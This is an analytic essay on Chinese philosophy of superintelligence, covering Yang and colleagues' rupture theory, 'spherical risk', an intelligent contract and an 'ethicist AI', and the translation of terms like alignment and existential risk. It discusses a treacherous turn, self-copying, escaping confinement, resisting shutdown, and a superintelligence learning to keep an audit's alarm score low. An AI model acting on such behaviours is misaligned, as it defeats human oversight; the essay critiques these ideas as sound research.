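Yang disputes the common picture of AI development as a continuous path from narrow systems, which do one kind of task, through general ones to superintelligence. He compares the real development to a rock that has cracked without splitting apart. The last step below comes from the 2026 report, Yang, Chen and colleagues' *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*.

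- Y1. The continuous picture treats AI as a tool that keeps getting better.
- Y2. AI is changing from a tool into an agent. This is the technical rupture.
- Y3. Such an agent can gain knowledge from experience that no human body could have, so it becomes a new kind of knower. This is the philosophical rupture.
- Y4. A superintelligence would be another subject facing humanity, and would change the conditions of human existence. This is the ontological rupture.
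- Y5. So the usual way of managing AI risks, which is to identify them, measure them and then control them, will fail for superintelligence.

For Y2, Yang relies on RT-2, a robot-control model that Google DeepMind trained on both robot movements and material from the internet. It could follow commands that were missing from its robot training, such as moving an object onto a particular number, and could pick out something to use as a makeshift hammer. Yang sees the beginnings of a subject in this. The experiment is good evidence that a robot can apply what it learned from the internet, but choosing a hammer for a task set by somebody else does not require a self.

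Yang takes the idea of a philosophical rupture from Tobias Rees, who once led a programme at the Berggruen Institute. His own version in Y3 starts from the usual sources of human knowledge: perception, memory, induction and testimony. A language model stores information but, in Yang's view, does not really remember it, yet it produces useful knowledge. Machines that learn directly from their surroundings, or from other species, could also know things that people cannot experience.

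Y4 builds on Zhao's ontological event. Zhao and Wang Tian'en call the change that AI brings an "upgrade of existence" (存在的升级), because it opens up new ways of living. Yang thinks "upgrade" suggests continuity, so he proposes a "leap of existence" (存在的飞跃) for superintelligence. The phrase comes from the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, who wrote about the faith of Abraham, who was ready to sacrifice his son at God's command. Yang writes that people trust ordinary AI conditionally, but perhaps they can only trust a superintelligence as Abraham trusted God. Bostrom's treacherous turn is an argument against this kind of trust, which people would give without evidence of the machine's goals.

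The ruptures are also compatible with continuous development. Yang compares technical change to bubbles bursting in boiling water, but steady heating is what makes water boil. Likewise, in Yudkowsky's model of self-improvement, the return on each round can rise smoothly from 0.99 to 1.01, crossing the threshold at 1. Yang cites Good for the idea that machines will design themselves after humanity's last invention, so he already had an account of how gradual progress could produce a sudden break.

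Y2 to Y4 do not sufficiently support Y5. People already estimate and limit the risks from agents that are not tools, such as criminals, companies and foreign armies. A superintelligence is harder to control because it could outwit its controllers, which depends on its ability, not on whether it counts as a subject.

### Spherical risk

Yang and his co-authors propose the concept of "spherical risk" (球状风险) in place of the usual approach. It comes from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who argued in his trilogy *Spheres* that people always exist within shared spaces that form them. In his terms, a "bubble" is an intimate space, such as the one between a mother and child or between lovers. A "globe" is a large community, such as a nation or a religion. "Foam" is modern society, where people live in many small bubbles that touch but remain separate.

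Yang and colleagues argue that people and AI now form new spaces of this kind, and that the danger comes from tension within the relationship, which gradually changes what a person thinks, feels and wants. Their example is Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old American who became emotionally attached to Google's chatbot Gemini in August 2025 and took his own life two months later. His father sued Google. Yang and colleagues describe the relationship as a distorted bubble in which a machine took the place of a partner or relative but could not take on that person's responsibilities.

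The concept helps identify a harm that a list of technical faults could miss, since a chatbot can work as designed and still isolate its user. But Gemini is not a superintelligence. The Chinese version of the report separates the "empirical" risks of narrow and general AI from the "ontological" risks of superintelligence, and this case should belong to the first group. If today's chatbots already create spherical risk, that risk can't distinguish superintelligence from other AI.

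The report also claims that nobody can assign probabilities to such risks. That is too strong, because researchers could compare rates of isolation and self-harm in heavy chatbot users with those in similar people who do not use chatbots. Like statistics on smoking, the results would give probabilities for groups but would not predict what will happen to a particular user.

### A contract with machines

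Yang's main remedy is a contract between people and superintelligence. He had already suggested it in a 2024 article with Zhou Ying (周颖), which described "signing" with a superintelligence as a way for both sides to understand and shape each other. By April 2026 the idea had its own publication, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Fudan Think Tank Report Intelligent-Contract Ethics* (2026), which says the parties could always renegotiate the contract on an equal footing.

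The theory in the July report draws on European and American philosophy. The 17th-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people give up some of their freedom to a sovereign to escape a war of all against all. Yang and colleagues call a contract made from such necessity "negative", and observe that a state may leave such a contract when it becomes strong enough. Their "intelligent contract" is meant to be positive, a joint pursuit of a good life. They take an account of blame from the American philosopher Thomas Scanlon, so that people could hold a machine, along with its owners and developers, responsible for breaking the contract.

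A superintelligence would be like the state that has become strong enough to leave. Hobbes wrote that covenants without the sword are "but words", and the authors concede that human force would be far weaker than the machine's. They answer that the contract must give each person and each superintelligence an equal vote, because a machine would have no reason to obey a command. But an equal vote gives it no reason to keep its word either, unless it already values fairness or gains from cooperating. The contract therefore depends on motivation selection, the problem it was supposed to help solve.

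Equal votes raise another difficulty, because programs can copy themselves. If a program and each of its copies made one new copy every hour, and had enough hardware, they would outnumber the world's 8 billion people after 33 hours. The rule would need to specify whether a copy counts as a new voter. Equality also conflicts with the report's promise that humans will keep the final decision.

The practical version of the contract would work in stages.

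1. The system compares its prediction errors on a text with those of a reference model, and adds up the differences word by word.
2. If the total passes a set threshold, the system treats this as a sign of "moral friction" and starts an audit.
3. A logic program looks for rules that conflict, such as one that requires a robot to enter a house to save someone and another that forbids it to enter.
4. If it cannot reconcile them, the system stops and describes the problem to a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public.
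5. The committee decides, and its ruling becomes a new rule for the system.

The third stage uses a logic with four values (true, false, both and neither). This is useful because in ordinary logic a contradiction proves everything. From "the robot enters" it follows that "the robot enters or the moon is cheese", and adding "the robot does not enter" then proves that the moon is cheese. In the four-valued logic, the conflict counts as "both" and nothing absurd follows. But this logic does not settle what the robot should do, and the person in the house may not have time to wait for a committee.

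The first stage is less sound, because prediction error measures surprise and not moral difficulty. A recipe in an unfamiliar dialect might raise the alarm while a fluent request for help with fraud does not. The threshold in the report's sample program is 0.5, so a system whose prediction error exceeded the reference model's by only 0.01 per word would stop after about fifty words. The differences can also be negative, so an easy passage can cancel out a troubling one. A superintelligence might also learn which actions keep the total low.

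### The ethicist AI

An "ethicist AI" (伦理学家AI) would supervise the contract. It is meant as a philosophical counterpart to Bengio's "scientist AI", a system that would explain the world and make predictions without pursuing goals of its own. In his September 2025 paper, Yang reports that critics often find Bengio's idea too idealistic. He also discusses plans to slow superintelligence down, for example by feeding large models synthetic data until their performance collapses.

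The first part of the ethicist AI would map moral opinions instead of learning a single set of values. It would ask people from different cultures to rate an act and treat their answers as points in a space. Opinions on theft might form one cluster and opinions on abortion two, and the contract would leave room for both views on abortion. This is a sensible answer to Wang Tian'en's worry about whose values to choose, but it works only where both views can coexist, and a machine cannot both obey and refuse a shutdown order.

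The second part would settle conflicts by finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no party can improve on by changing only its own. In the report's example, a medical AI gives priority to young patients and a religious AI treats all lives as equal. They might agree to favour the young in 80% of cases and the old in 20%. The report gives no payoffs, so these numbers do not follow from the theory. An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone, or reflect only who is stronger. If people could not resist a superintelligence, one equilibrium might be that it takes what it wants and they give way.

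The third part would test the contract against extreme situations, such as contact with extraterrestrials, and call all parties together when it found a fault. According to the report, its highest power is to convene, not to judge. Even so, it would have more authority than Bengio's system, which is supposed to be safe because it has no goals.

The report draws on Chinese classics to explain when these measures should be taken. In the *Book of Changes*, hoarfrost underfoot is a sign that solid ice is coming. In a story from the *Han Feizi*, a work of political philosophy from the third century BC, the physician Bian Que repeatedly tells a duke that he is ill. The duke feels well and ignores him until the disease has reached his marrow and nobody can cure it. The report matches the stages of the disease to increasingly strong responses, from ethical guidelines to law.

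The story recommends early action, and nothing in it comes from Western writing on AI. But it describes a danger that grows gradually, which fits badly with a theory of ruptures. It also depends on a physician who can see a disease that the patient can't feel. A machine preparing a treacherous turn would show no symptoms, so its makers would need a way to look inside it.

### What the references show

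Four of the 56 references repeat earlier ones, which leaves 52 works. Thirteen of these come from Chinese authors or institutions and 37 from elsewhere. Of the other two, one combines an American dataset with a Chinese one, and the other's origin is unclear from the list. Chinese works make up about a quarter of the list, compared with 14 of 23 in the 2021 paper by Liu Yuqing and colleagues. Bostrom is no longer cited, even though the share of foreign sources has grown.

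Only 30 of the 52 works in the reference list have a footnote in the report, so the text may not use the rest. The other 22 include *Human Compatible* by Stuart Russell, which is the work on the list closest to Bostrom's book, and a study of how interpreters predict what a speaker will say next. The table counts both the full list and the works with footnotes. A few authors could belong in more than one group.

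| Kind of work | In the list | With a footnote | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese philosophers | 7 | 6 | Yang, Zhao, Wang Tian'en |
| Western philosophers | 11 | 6 | Sloterdijk, Scanlon |
| AI scientists, laboratories and datasets | 9 | 5 | Bengio, Russell |
| Governments, organisations, open letters and news | 12 | 7 | The 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training |
| Applied ethics, law and social science | 13 | 6 | The study of interpreters |

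The footnotes cite equal numbers of works by Chinese and Western philosophers, although Yang wrote or co-wrote two of the Chinese works. Those by Zhao and Wang Tian'en support the claim that AI changes human existence, while most of the theory of risk and contracts comes from Sloterdijk, Hobbes and Scanlon.

Only three of the 52 titles mention superintelligence. Most of the other works concern the ethics and regulation of existing AI, which suits the report's practical aims. The 17 July announcement from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance lists legal scholars and the vice-president of a standards institute among the advisers. It also describes a companion volume on a slogan from the technology company Tencent.

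Superintelligence has certainly become a common subject, though Bostrom's idea of it may not have. In February 2026 China Daily's *Superintelligence development* printed parts of an interview in which Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told a commentator from People's Daily why safety should come first. Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" is also now used without his name. When Yang and colleagues write that superintelligent systems will improve themselves, they footnote a 2026 article in *Science* with "the next intelligence explosion" in its title and do not mention Good.

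Bostrom's conclusions appear in a similar way. The reports warn that machines may copy themselves and that a superintelligence would soon escape any confinement. But they do not argue that intelligence can be combined with any goal, or that good behaviour in tests may be misleading. The 2021 paper borrowed much more of Bostrom's reasoning. By 2026 the fear of losing control no longer needed a citation, and the group had replaced most of his argument with another.

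### Experience in the definition

Yang and colleagues differ most from Bostrom in how they define superintelligence. In the Chinese version, they write that the term no longer just describes something that exceeds all human abilities. It now means something that has first-person experience and self-awareness, knows how to preserve itself and acts autonomously. In the English version, they write more cautiously that such agents "may be understood as" having first-person experience. Elsewhere in both versions, they define superintelligence by ability alone, and their glossary includes both meanings.

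Yang also takes a third approach in *超级智能与存在论难题的破解* ("Superintelligence and the Resolution of Ontological Dilemmas"), published in 2026, where he interprets superintelligence by its function, as something that might solve problems beyond human experience. In the November article he had compared it to the god who appears at the end of a Greek play to rescue a stuck plot.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence leaves open whether it is conscious. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, has separate sections on whether machines have moral status and how to make superintelligent machines use their abilities for good. A machine could therefore be dangerous or deserve moral concern without both being true.

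Like Zhao's definition of superintelligence, the one based on experience excludes a machine that outperforms people at everything but feels nothing. Bostrom's argument still applies to such a machine. If a government used this definition in its safety rules, the rules would not cover that machine. The government would also first have to find out which machines have experience, and no accepted test for this exists. It would be safer to base the rules on ability, which people can at least partly measure.

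The new definition also assumes self-preservation, which Bostrom tries to explain as an instrumental goal that even an unconscious machine may have. Yang and colleagues make it one of the features of a superintelligence, so their definition gives no reason to expect it in anything else.

The definition suits Yang's remedy better than his warning, because a party to a contract that can make promises and deserve blame may have to be a subject with experiences. But it causes trouble for his answer to the shutdown problem. In the September paper he proposes that a superintelligence should treat "humans as ends" and turn itself off when ordered to, without arguing or making copies of itself. In November he compared this to human self-sacrifice. The principle of treating humans as ends comes from Immanuel Kant, who applied it to every rational being. If a superintelligence is a subject with experiences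 of its own, it is an end too, and people would need a much better reason to switch it off than to switch off a tool.

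## How the Chinese terms were formed

Yang and colleagues tie 超级智能 to first-person experience, but the word consists only of "super" (超级) and "intelligence" (智能). Translators could choose among several Chinese words for most of the English terms, and some of their choices changed what the argument seemed to be about. The table gives the earliest datable use found for each term in writing on AI, though older uses may well exist. The Chinese version of Yudkowsky's 2006 paper contains several of the ideas under other names, but it can be dated only to 2008 or later.

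| English term | Main Chinese form | Earliest datable use found | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | 超级智能, "super intelligence" | Title of Bostrom's book, 2015 | 超人工智能, 超级人工智能, 超级智慧 |
| Singularity | 奇点, "strange point" | Title of Kurzweil's book, October 2011 | 技术奇点, 奇点论 |
| Intelligence explosion | 智能爆炸, "intelligence explosion" or "smart explosion" | Title of a business book, October 2015 | 智力爆炸 |
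| Strong AI | 强人工智能, "strong artificial intelligence" | Jiang's interview, April 2015 | 通用人工智能 ("general AI") |
| Alignment | 对齐, "to line up" | Yang and Zhou, 2024 | 友好人工智能, 动机选择 |
| Existential risk | 存在性风险, "existence-type risk" | Wang Tian'en, 2020 | 生存危机, 生存性风险, 存在论风险 |

### Superintelligence and the singularity

Bostrom's word "superintelligence" does not include "artificial", and his book also considers improved biological brains. The Chinese term 超级智能 is equally broad. The WeChat essay of February 2015 used 超人工智能, "super artificial intelligence", which covers only machines. Although the first two characters of this term also spell "superman" (超人), it divides into 超 ("super") and 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence").

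The form of the term used on WeChat suited Tim Urban's essay, which divides AI into narrow, general and super. In Jiang's interview that April, the three steps are weak, strong and super AI, which makes superintelligence look like a more advanced version of the same technology. Ten years later, Yang criticized this view as the "continuity theory" of AI.

William Wang used three forms in his June 2015 column: 超级智能 in the title of Urban's essay, 超人工智能 when quoting its conclusion, and 超级人工智能 in a prediction by Vernor Vinge. The last two are still used as alternatives to the first. Yang listed both 超级智能 and 超级人工智能 as keywords for his 2026 paper on ontological dilemmas, perhaps so that a search for either would find it. In a text from 2015 or 2016, 超人工智能 is a slight sign that the author had read the WeChat essay, but in later texts it is little evidence of this because the form had become common.

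The translator of Yudkowsky's paper mostly wrote 超级智慧, though 超级智能 appears in the translation in the title of a work by Bill Hibbard. 智慧 can mean "wisdom" as well as "intelligence". In Taiwan it is part of the normal term for AI, but a mainland reader could easily picture a super-wise machine, and a wise machine sounds unlikely to destroy its makers. Yudkowsky meant his cheesecake example to stop readers from inferring motives from ability in this way.

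In the glossary of their 2026 Fudan report, Yang and colleagues distinguish a "realist" understanding of 超级智能, as machine intelligence beyond the human level, from a sceptical "non-realist" one, in which the word is a talking point or a publicity strategy. The title of their English edition uses "ASI" for 超级智能, restoring the word "artificial", which the Chinese term omits.

Chinese mathematicians and physicists already used 奇点 for a point where a quantity such as density becomes infinite, and English-speaking futurists had borrowed "singularity" from the same fields. But 点 means "point", and Kurzweil describes the singularity as a period of very rapid change. William Wang first defines it as "a certain period" in the future, then writes of a singularity "moment" in 2045. The essay's WeChat title describes AI as "reaching" the singularity. A point is easier to date than a period, so the Chinese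 word may have made 2045 seem more central to Kurzweil's theory than it is.

Critics later added 论, "theory" or "doctrine", to make 奇点论. Wang Shuixing (王水兴), a professor of Marxism, puts it first in a list of "doomsday" theories in *人工智能与马克思人的本质的"新确证"* ("AI and the 'New Confirmation' of Marx's Human Essence"). The others are the end of humanity, a useless class, a new alienation and absolute unemployment. *基于ChatGPT的人工智能奇点论反思* (2024), a critique prompted by ChatGPT, attributes to 奇点论 a fear of mass unemployment and the assumptions that the world is number and that people are machines. Good's argument requires none of these. A search for 奇点论 may therefore return texts mainly about work under capitalism alongside texts about self-improving machines.

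### An explosion of smart products

智能 is a noun meaning "intelligence", but it also means "smart", as in 智能手机, "smartphone". 智能爆炸 can therefore mean a sudden abundance of smart things, much as 信息爆炸 ("information explosion") means a glut of information. The business book of October 2015 used the term in this sense.

The notice of the book describes a wave of smart technology passing through China in four stages: a "human-machine age" for the traditional internet, a "person-to-person age" for the mobile internet, a "machine-person age" for the internet of things, and an age of 智人 for AI. 智人 is the usual Chinese name for *Homo sapiens*, but here it means the new kind of person that people and robots will become. In this account, people rely too heavily on smart products, and their feelings become poorer and their thinking more linear. The description uses the word "explosive" once, for the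 prediction that this age is coming.

Yudkowsky's translator called Good's idea 智力爆炸. 智力 means intellect, as in the Chinese for "intelligence test", and is not used to describe phones. This form would have prevented the misunderstanding, but 智能爆炸 became more common. Someone searching for 智能爆炸 would find the business book, which does not contain Good's argument, and miss Yudkowsky's paper, which explains it at length.

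### Strong AI, with or without a mind

John Searle introduced the term "strong AI" in 1980 to name the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. "Weak AI" was the more modest claim that computers are useful for studying the mind. In both English and Chinese, the terms later came to mean kinds of machine, and authors disagreed about which kind each term meant.

Chinese writers use 强人工智能 (strong AI) in different senses. William Wang writes that a machine that reaches it has a higher IQ than humans, while Zhai and Peng describe such a machine as self-aware and deserving of rights. Wang Yanyu calls the major future danger from AI "strong AI risk" (强人工智能风险). *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, Zeng and Sun's survey of Chinese students, researchers and others, defines strong AI as including both human-level AI and superintelligence. The Fudan report by Yang and colleagues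 instead uses 强AI for general AI and treats superintelligence as a further level.

Zeng and Sun's survey shows how hard it is to remove Searle's meaning from "strong AI" by redefining it. They collected 1,032 valid responses between May and July 2021, when, they say, the term was much less familiar than it later became. Although their definition does not mention minds, some participants who thought strong AI impossible explained that it depended on consciousness and emotions, which no machine could produce. Overall, 68.41% thought strong AI would pose a risk to human existence, and 77.13% thought people should develop it anyway. These figures combine answers from people who imagined a conscious machine and people who imagined only a very capable one.

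The double meaning also makes a bad argument look sound.

- E1. Strong AI must have a mind.
- E2. No machine can have a mind.
- E3. So strong AI is impossible.
- E4. Machines threaten humanity only if they reach strong AI.
- E5. So machines will never threaten humanity.

E1 is true in Searle's sense of "strong", but E4 is plausible only if "strong" refers to ability, so E5 does not follow. An author can avoid the problem by using 通用人工智能 for ability and 强人工智能 for minds, but many use both terms without saying how they differ. In November 2025, Yang criticised a classification of AI into six types for this kind of confusion. He found it fussy and saw no obvious difference between some types, such as human-like and general intelligence.

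### Lining machines up with people

Chinese office workers knew 对齐 ("align") as the word-processor command for aligning text. Before it became the term for giving machines the right goals, Yudkowsky's translator used 友好人工智能 ("friendly AI"), Zhai and Peng discussed implanting values, and Liu Yuqing and colleagues used 动机选择 ("motivation selection"). Engineers probably used 对齐 in this sense before philosophers did.

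By 2024 Yang and Zhou were complaining that people misunderstood "alignment" in two ways. Some took it to mean putting values into a machine, which leads to what Yang and Zhou call the "value-embedding trap". Others took it to be purely technical, which hides the real problem and may cause greater harm.

When someone aligns text, the text moves and the margin stays fixed, so 对齐 ("alignment") can suggest that machines must adjust to people and never the other way round. Xia objects to this one-sidedness and proposes "value symbiosis", while Yang and colleagues describe a trend from one-way 对齐 to two-way 共契 ("joint contract"). But 对齐 can also describe mutual adjustment, since colleagues use it for comparing notes until they agree. English "alignment" can likewise be one-way or mutual.

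The Fudan report is inconsistent about what kind of problem alignment is. In a table of ethical issues, Yang and colleagues put value alignment next to privacy, among the problems that engineers can turn into technical ones. In the neighbouring column they use 对齐化, roughly "a matter of alignment", to describe dilemmas that nobody can resolve by writing code.

对齐 can also mean matching humans in ability, which has nothing to do with values. Yang uses it this way in the November article, where he summarises a common view of progress as a sequence from imitating humans to 对齐 to surpassing them. Elsewhere he calls the same step 比肩, "shoulder to shoulder". Anyone counting occurrences of 对齐 as evidence of interest in AI safety would have to exclude the one in this sequence.

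### Existential risk as a matter of survival

In Bostrom's "existential risk", "existential" is just the adjective from "existence", but existentialist philosophers also use it for questions about how a person should live in the face of death. The English word can carry both meanings, but a Chinese translator has to choose 生存 (survival), 存在 (existence or being) or a compound of either.

Yudkowsky's translator used 生存 ("survival") for "existential", translating "existential risk" as 生存危机 ("survival crisis") and "existential catastrophe" as 生存灾难 ("survival catastrophe"). The translation also narrows the definition of existential catastrophe. Yudkowsky's English definition, which he attributes to Bostrom, includes events that destroy part of the potential of intelligent life, while the Chinese version requires the event to wipe out all intelligent life on Earth or all potential for producing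 it. If humanity survived forever under a tyranny that prevented most of what it could have achieved, this would be an existential catastrophe only under the English definition.

生存 ("survival") can also mean making a living. Yao Xu and Zhang Ao (2024), in *人工智能生存性风险* ("Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence"), write that the risk may end in human extinction but in its present form has already caused social problems involving algorithms and jobs. Bostrom would not call unemployment an existential risk, or an early stage of one. The word 生存 makes it easier to extend the term to unemployment, because someone who loses a job may well have trouble surviving.

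### From existence to ontology

Wang Tian'en's 存在性风险 is the closest match to the English term, since 存在 is the ordinary verb "to exist". But a translator who chooses 存在 over 生存 is also using the standard translation of the German philosopher Martin Heidegger's "being", and the word that forms 存在论, "ontology", when 论 is added.

A text can move from human extinction to the meaning of existence within a few sentences. 劉善雅 (2025), a co-director of a bioethics centre in Hong Kong, asks in the newspaper column *人類能逃離存在危機嗎？* ("Can Humanity Escape an Existential Crisis?") whether AI will lead to human extinction. The column was prompted by a statement in which more than 850 public figures called for a halt to work on superintelligence. It soon treats the threat as an opportunity to re-examine the meaning of human existence (存在意義), though it ends by returning to the possibility of extinction.

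The 2026 Fudan report completes the change. Yang and colleagues do not include extinction among their three examples of 存在论风险 ("ontological risk"), which are changes in the way people exist, changes in the way they live, and the "upgrade of existence".

Yang had tried to separate the different ideas in September 2025. In the abstract of his paper on catastrophic risks, he writes that scholars have three concepts for the issues superintelligence raises: the "existential problem" among philosophers, "ontological risk" among social scientists, and "catastrophic risk" among scientists.

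The abstract does not define the three terms, but the November article helps clarify the first two. It describes the appearance of a new kind of being as an ontological rupture, which causes an existential problem (生存论问题) for the people who have to live with that being. Catastrophic risk is the kind of harm that technical measures might prevent. Yang lists measures including distilling data to weaken a superintelligence and "superalignment", which he thinks faces the paradox that the weak would have to defeat the strong.

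On this reading, the benevolent machine ruler that worries Zhao would cause an ontological change and an existential problem, but no catastrophe. A superintelligence that killed everyone overnight would cause a catastrophe but not an existential problem, because nobody would be left to have one.

The distinction is useful because the two cases call for different responses. But it puts extinction under "catastrophic risk", a term that Bostrom uses more broadly. He would call a disaster that killed 99% of people a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild. He thinks the death of the last 1% would make an enormous difference, because it would also prevent all future generations. None of Yang's three concepts distinguishes extinction from a disaster that humanity could recover from.

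The assignment to disciplines is also odd, because ontology is a branch of philosophy and Yang and colleagues credit the ontological view to two philosophers, Zhao and Wang Tian'en. The Fudan group did not distinguish the terms consistently either. The key findings of the 2026 report connect spherical risk with 生存论, while the abstract places it at the level of 存在论. The introduction assigns ontological risks to superintelligence, but a later passage assigns them to AI in general and uses "catastrophic" only for superintelligence. The glossary has an entry for negative log-likelihood loss but none for existential risk, ontological risk, catastrophic risk, alignment, the singularity or strong AI.

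### Did the translation change the subject?

Wang Tian'en's writings are the best evidence that the translation drew philosophers' attention from extinction towards being. In 2020 he wrote about 存在性风险 as something that could devastate humanity. In a 2022 article, which Yang and colleagues cite, he argued that AI would have extraordinary ontological consequences (存在论后果) whether it evolved by itself or merged with people. This sequence fits the theory, but Wang may have taken up the new question for other reasons, and the earlier paper was already about the ethics of making a world.

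English speakers have made the same move without any translation, so the ambiguity of "existential" was enough to produce it. Eisikovits (2023), in *AI Is an Existential Threat*, an opinion piece for *Scientific American*, argues that the risk is "more philosophical than apocalyptic".

Korean is a useful comparison because its usual translation of "existential risk", 실존적 위험, is even more philosophical. The word 실존 (*siljon*) is also the first part of the Korean for "existentialism". Yet Yi Sang-wook (이상욱, 2020) argues in *인공지능과 인간의 실존적 위험* ("Artificial Intelligence and Existential Risk") that people should pay less attention to *siljonjeok* ("existential") risk and more to *silcheonjeok* ("practical") risk, such as AI that reproduces prejudice and discrimination. This suggests that the word does not decide the subject, since Korean philosophers would otherwise have turned to questions of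 being as well.

Choosing 生存 would not have prevented the change either. Chinese philosophers also use 生存 for existence in Heidegger's sense, as Yang does in 生存论问题. *The Flesh of Cost*, a 2026 preprint, translates "existential cost" as 生存性代价 and draws on existentialism to explain it. The term refers to the irreversible physical consequences, including mortality, that people bear for their decisions and machines do not. Although the preprint is about responsibility, its term differs from Yao and Zhang's 生存性风险 only in the last two characters.

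Chinese philosophers also had their own reasons to discuss being. Zhao's ontology of making is older than Bostrom's book, so he did not need a translation of "existential risk" to take up the subject. Heidegger's influence was another reason. In *AI焦虑* ("AI Anxiety"), Shen Shoutao and Hu Daping (2025) use Heidegger's distinction between fear (怕), which has a definite object, and anxiety (畏), which concerns one's whole existence, to explain how people feel about the race between DeepSeek and ChatGPT. They define AI anxiety as unease about being replaced, and their argument does not require the concept of existential risk.

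The translation probably made the step to ontology easier without causing it. Philosophers already interested in ontology may also have chosen the word that suited them. One could test this by following authors from the same discipline over time. If those who began with 存在性风险 turned to ontology more often than those who began with 生存性风险, despite similar earlier interests, that would be a reason to attribute more of the shift to the word itself.

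### Spellings of names

The two usual Chinese spellings of Bostrom's name, 波斯特洛姆 and 博斯特罗姆, differ in pronunciation only in the tones of two syllables. Zhai and Peng use the first when they cite the CITIC edition, and Fang uses the second in his 2020 subtitle. Someone who heard the name in a lecture and typed it phonetically could produce either, so the spelling is weak evidence of which edition an author used.

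Rarer spellings are better evidence of what an author read. In the Chinese version of Yudkowsky's paper, Bostrom's name is spelled 博斯崔曼 only in the ninth section, on threats and hopes. The sections before and after it use 博斯特罗姆. Vinge's name also changes, from 文基 in the third section to 温基 in the ninth, and the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler is 德雷克斯勒 in the ninth but 卓克斯勒 in the eleventh. A second translator may have done the ninth section, or the same one may have returned to it after a break. A later author who wrote 博斯崔曼 had probably read that section, which describes how an AI could acquire nanotechnology and use people's atoms for something else.

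A rare spelling can also make a mention hard to find. Yang's November article names Bostrom as 鲍斯彻姆, so a search for either usual spelling would not find him. This can happen in English too. Yoshua Bengio's first name is 约书亚 in Chinese, which is also the Chinese name of the biblical Joshua. The English abstract of Yang's September paper refers to Bengio's proposal for a "scientist AI" as "Joshua's strategy" and omits his surname.

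## What counts across the wider literature show

To find out how common borrowing is among Chinese authors, someone would have to count the sources cited in hundreds of texts, not just read a few closely. Several researchers have counted Chinese papers on AI, but none seems to have counted the Western works those papers cite.

### Maps of keywords, authors and institutions

Han Ning (韩宁, 2024), in *人工智能伦理的研究现状、前沿演进与治理对策* ("Research Status, Frontier Evolution and Governance of AI Ethics"), analysed 1,365 papers on AI ethics from 2014 to 2024. The papers came from CNKI, China's main database of academic publications. Han Ning used CiteSpace, a program that draws a literature as a network, for example by joining keywords that appear in the same papers.

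In *中国人工智能研究热点与趋势* ("Research Frontiers and Trends of AI Research in China"), Zhu Dongyun and Chu Jianxun (朱东云、褚建勋, 2024) mapped the dates, journals, leading authors and institutions of papers on AI from 2017 to 2023, using the CSSCI, a selective index of Chinese journals in the humanities and social sciences. In their account, the field began to develop in 2017 and took off in 2018, mainly in philosophy, management, education and law. They list coming topics that include the status of intelligent machines and the labour market, but not superintelligence.

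Neither abstract mentions a count of foreign works cited. The third study, *Characteristics and Trends of the Network Structure in AI Ethics Research* (Yu and Lei, 2024), is a six-page conference paper that also uses CNKI. The network in its title could link authors, keywords or cited works, but the published record has no abstract to clarify which. So apparently no one has measured how much Chinese writing on superintelligence takes from Western authors.

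Reviews of the field don't answer this question either. In *如何认识人工智能的伦理冲突？* ("How to Understand the Ethical Conflicts of AI?"), Xie Hongming and colleagues (谢洪明, 2019) did a bibliometric analysis of Chinese and foreign research and divided attitudes to AI into traditional, cautious and optimistic. In *Research Progress and Trend on the Artificial Intelligence Ethics in China*, Lu Yi and Cui Zhongliang (2022) sorted Chinese research into four themes and called for an AI ethics "with Chinese characteristics". Counting the field's borrowed sources would show how far it is from having such an ethics.

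The growth of the field makes raw citation counts misleading. *人文社科领域人工智能研究论文及基金项目分析* ("An Analysis of AI Papers and Funded Projects in the Humanities and Social Sciences"; Wuhan University Library, 2021) found 6,188 CSSCI papers on AI between 2017 and September 2021. Chinese output rose quickly after the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national AI plan in July 2017, while world output took off only in 2019. The timing suggests that the plan encouraged the Chinese boom, though AlphaGo's victory in 2016 may have helped. Citations of Bostrom would probably have risen in those years even if interest in him had not. For example, if papers on AI grew from 50 to 500 a year and those citing him from 2 to 20, his share would stay at 4%.

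Keywords and abstracts also leave out sources. The abstract of *基于ChatGPT的人工智能奇点论反思*, the critique of singularity theory prompted by ChatGPT, sets out the theory's assumptions without naming any Western author. A keyword map could show that the paper discusses the singularity, but not whether it argues against Kurzweil, Bostrom or other Chinese critics.

### The data for a count

CNKI also sells a citation database. A 2025 CNKI product guide puts its size at more than 800 million citations, taken from notes as well as reference lists. According to *引文数据库产品介绍* (2023), an earlier product description, users can search it by cited work, author or publisher, so someone could look for papers that cite Bostrom and try to separate the CITIC edition from the Oxford one.

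The CSSCI is another possible source. CiteSpace's *CSSCI* (2018), a guide to using the program with that index, says its records include cited references in both Chinese and English. Another CiteSpace guide warns that the program can't analyse references if the downloaded file leaves them out, which may be why so many studies analyse only keywords. CiteSpace's figures show that the program could read 99.99% of the references in a CSSCI sample, but only about 80% in a less tidy set of Chinese data. Even when it can read the references, the program may still treat two spellings of Bostrom's name as two authors.

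Researchers in neighbouring fields have already used citation analysis, and the same methods would work for writing on superintelligence. Wang Linxu and Yan Chengxi (王林旭、严承希, 2020), in *情报学领域人工智能相关研究的文献计量分析及探析* ("A Bibliometric Analysis of AI Research in Information Science"), used co-citation, which links two works when later papers cite both. Wang Chen and colleagues (汪琛), in *医疗人工智能伦理研究的发展趋势* ("Development Trends of Ethical Research on AI in Medicine"), mapped the citation network of medical AI ethics.

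### Three papers, reference by reference

Three full papers show what such a count would involve. Han Shuifa (韩水法, 2019), a philosopher at Peking University, published *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the Era of Artificial Intelligence") in Social Sciences in China. Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun (2023), philosophers at Xiamen University, argue that people and AI could live together in harmony. Suo, Li and colleagues (2024), at Shanxi University and a nearby technical university, wrote *Engineering Safety and Ethical Challenges in 2045 Artificial Intelligence Singularity* in English.

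| Paper | Bostrom | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Han Shuifa, 2019 | English edition, two notes: how AI differs from the human mind; the singleton | Not cited |
| Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun, 2023 | English edition: definition and three forms of superintelligence | Chinese edition of 2011: the date 2045 |
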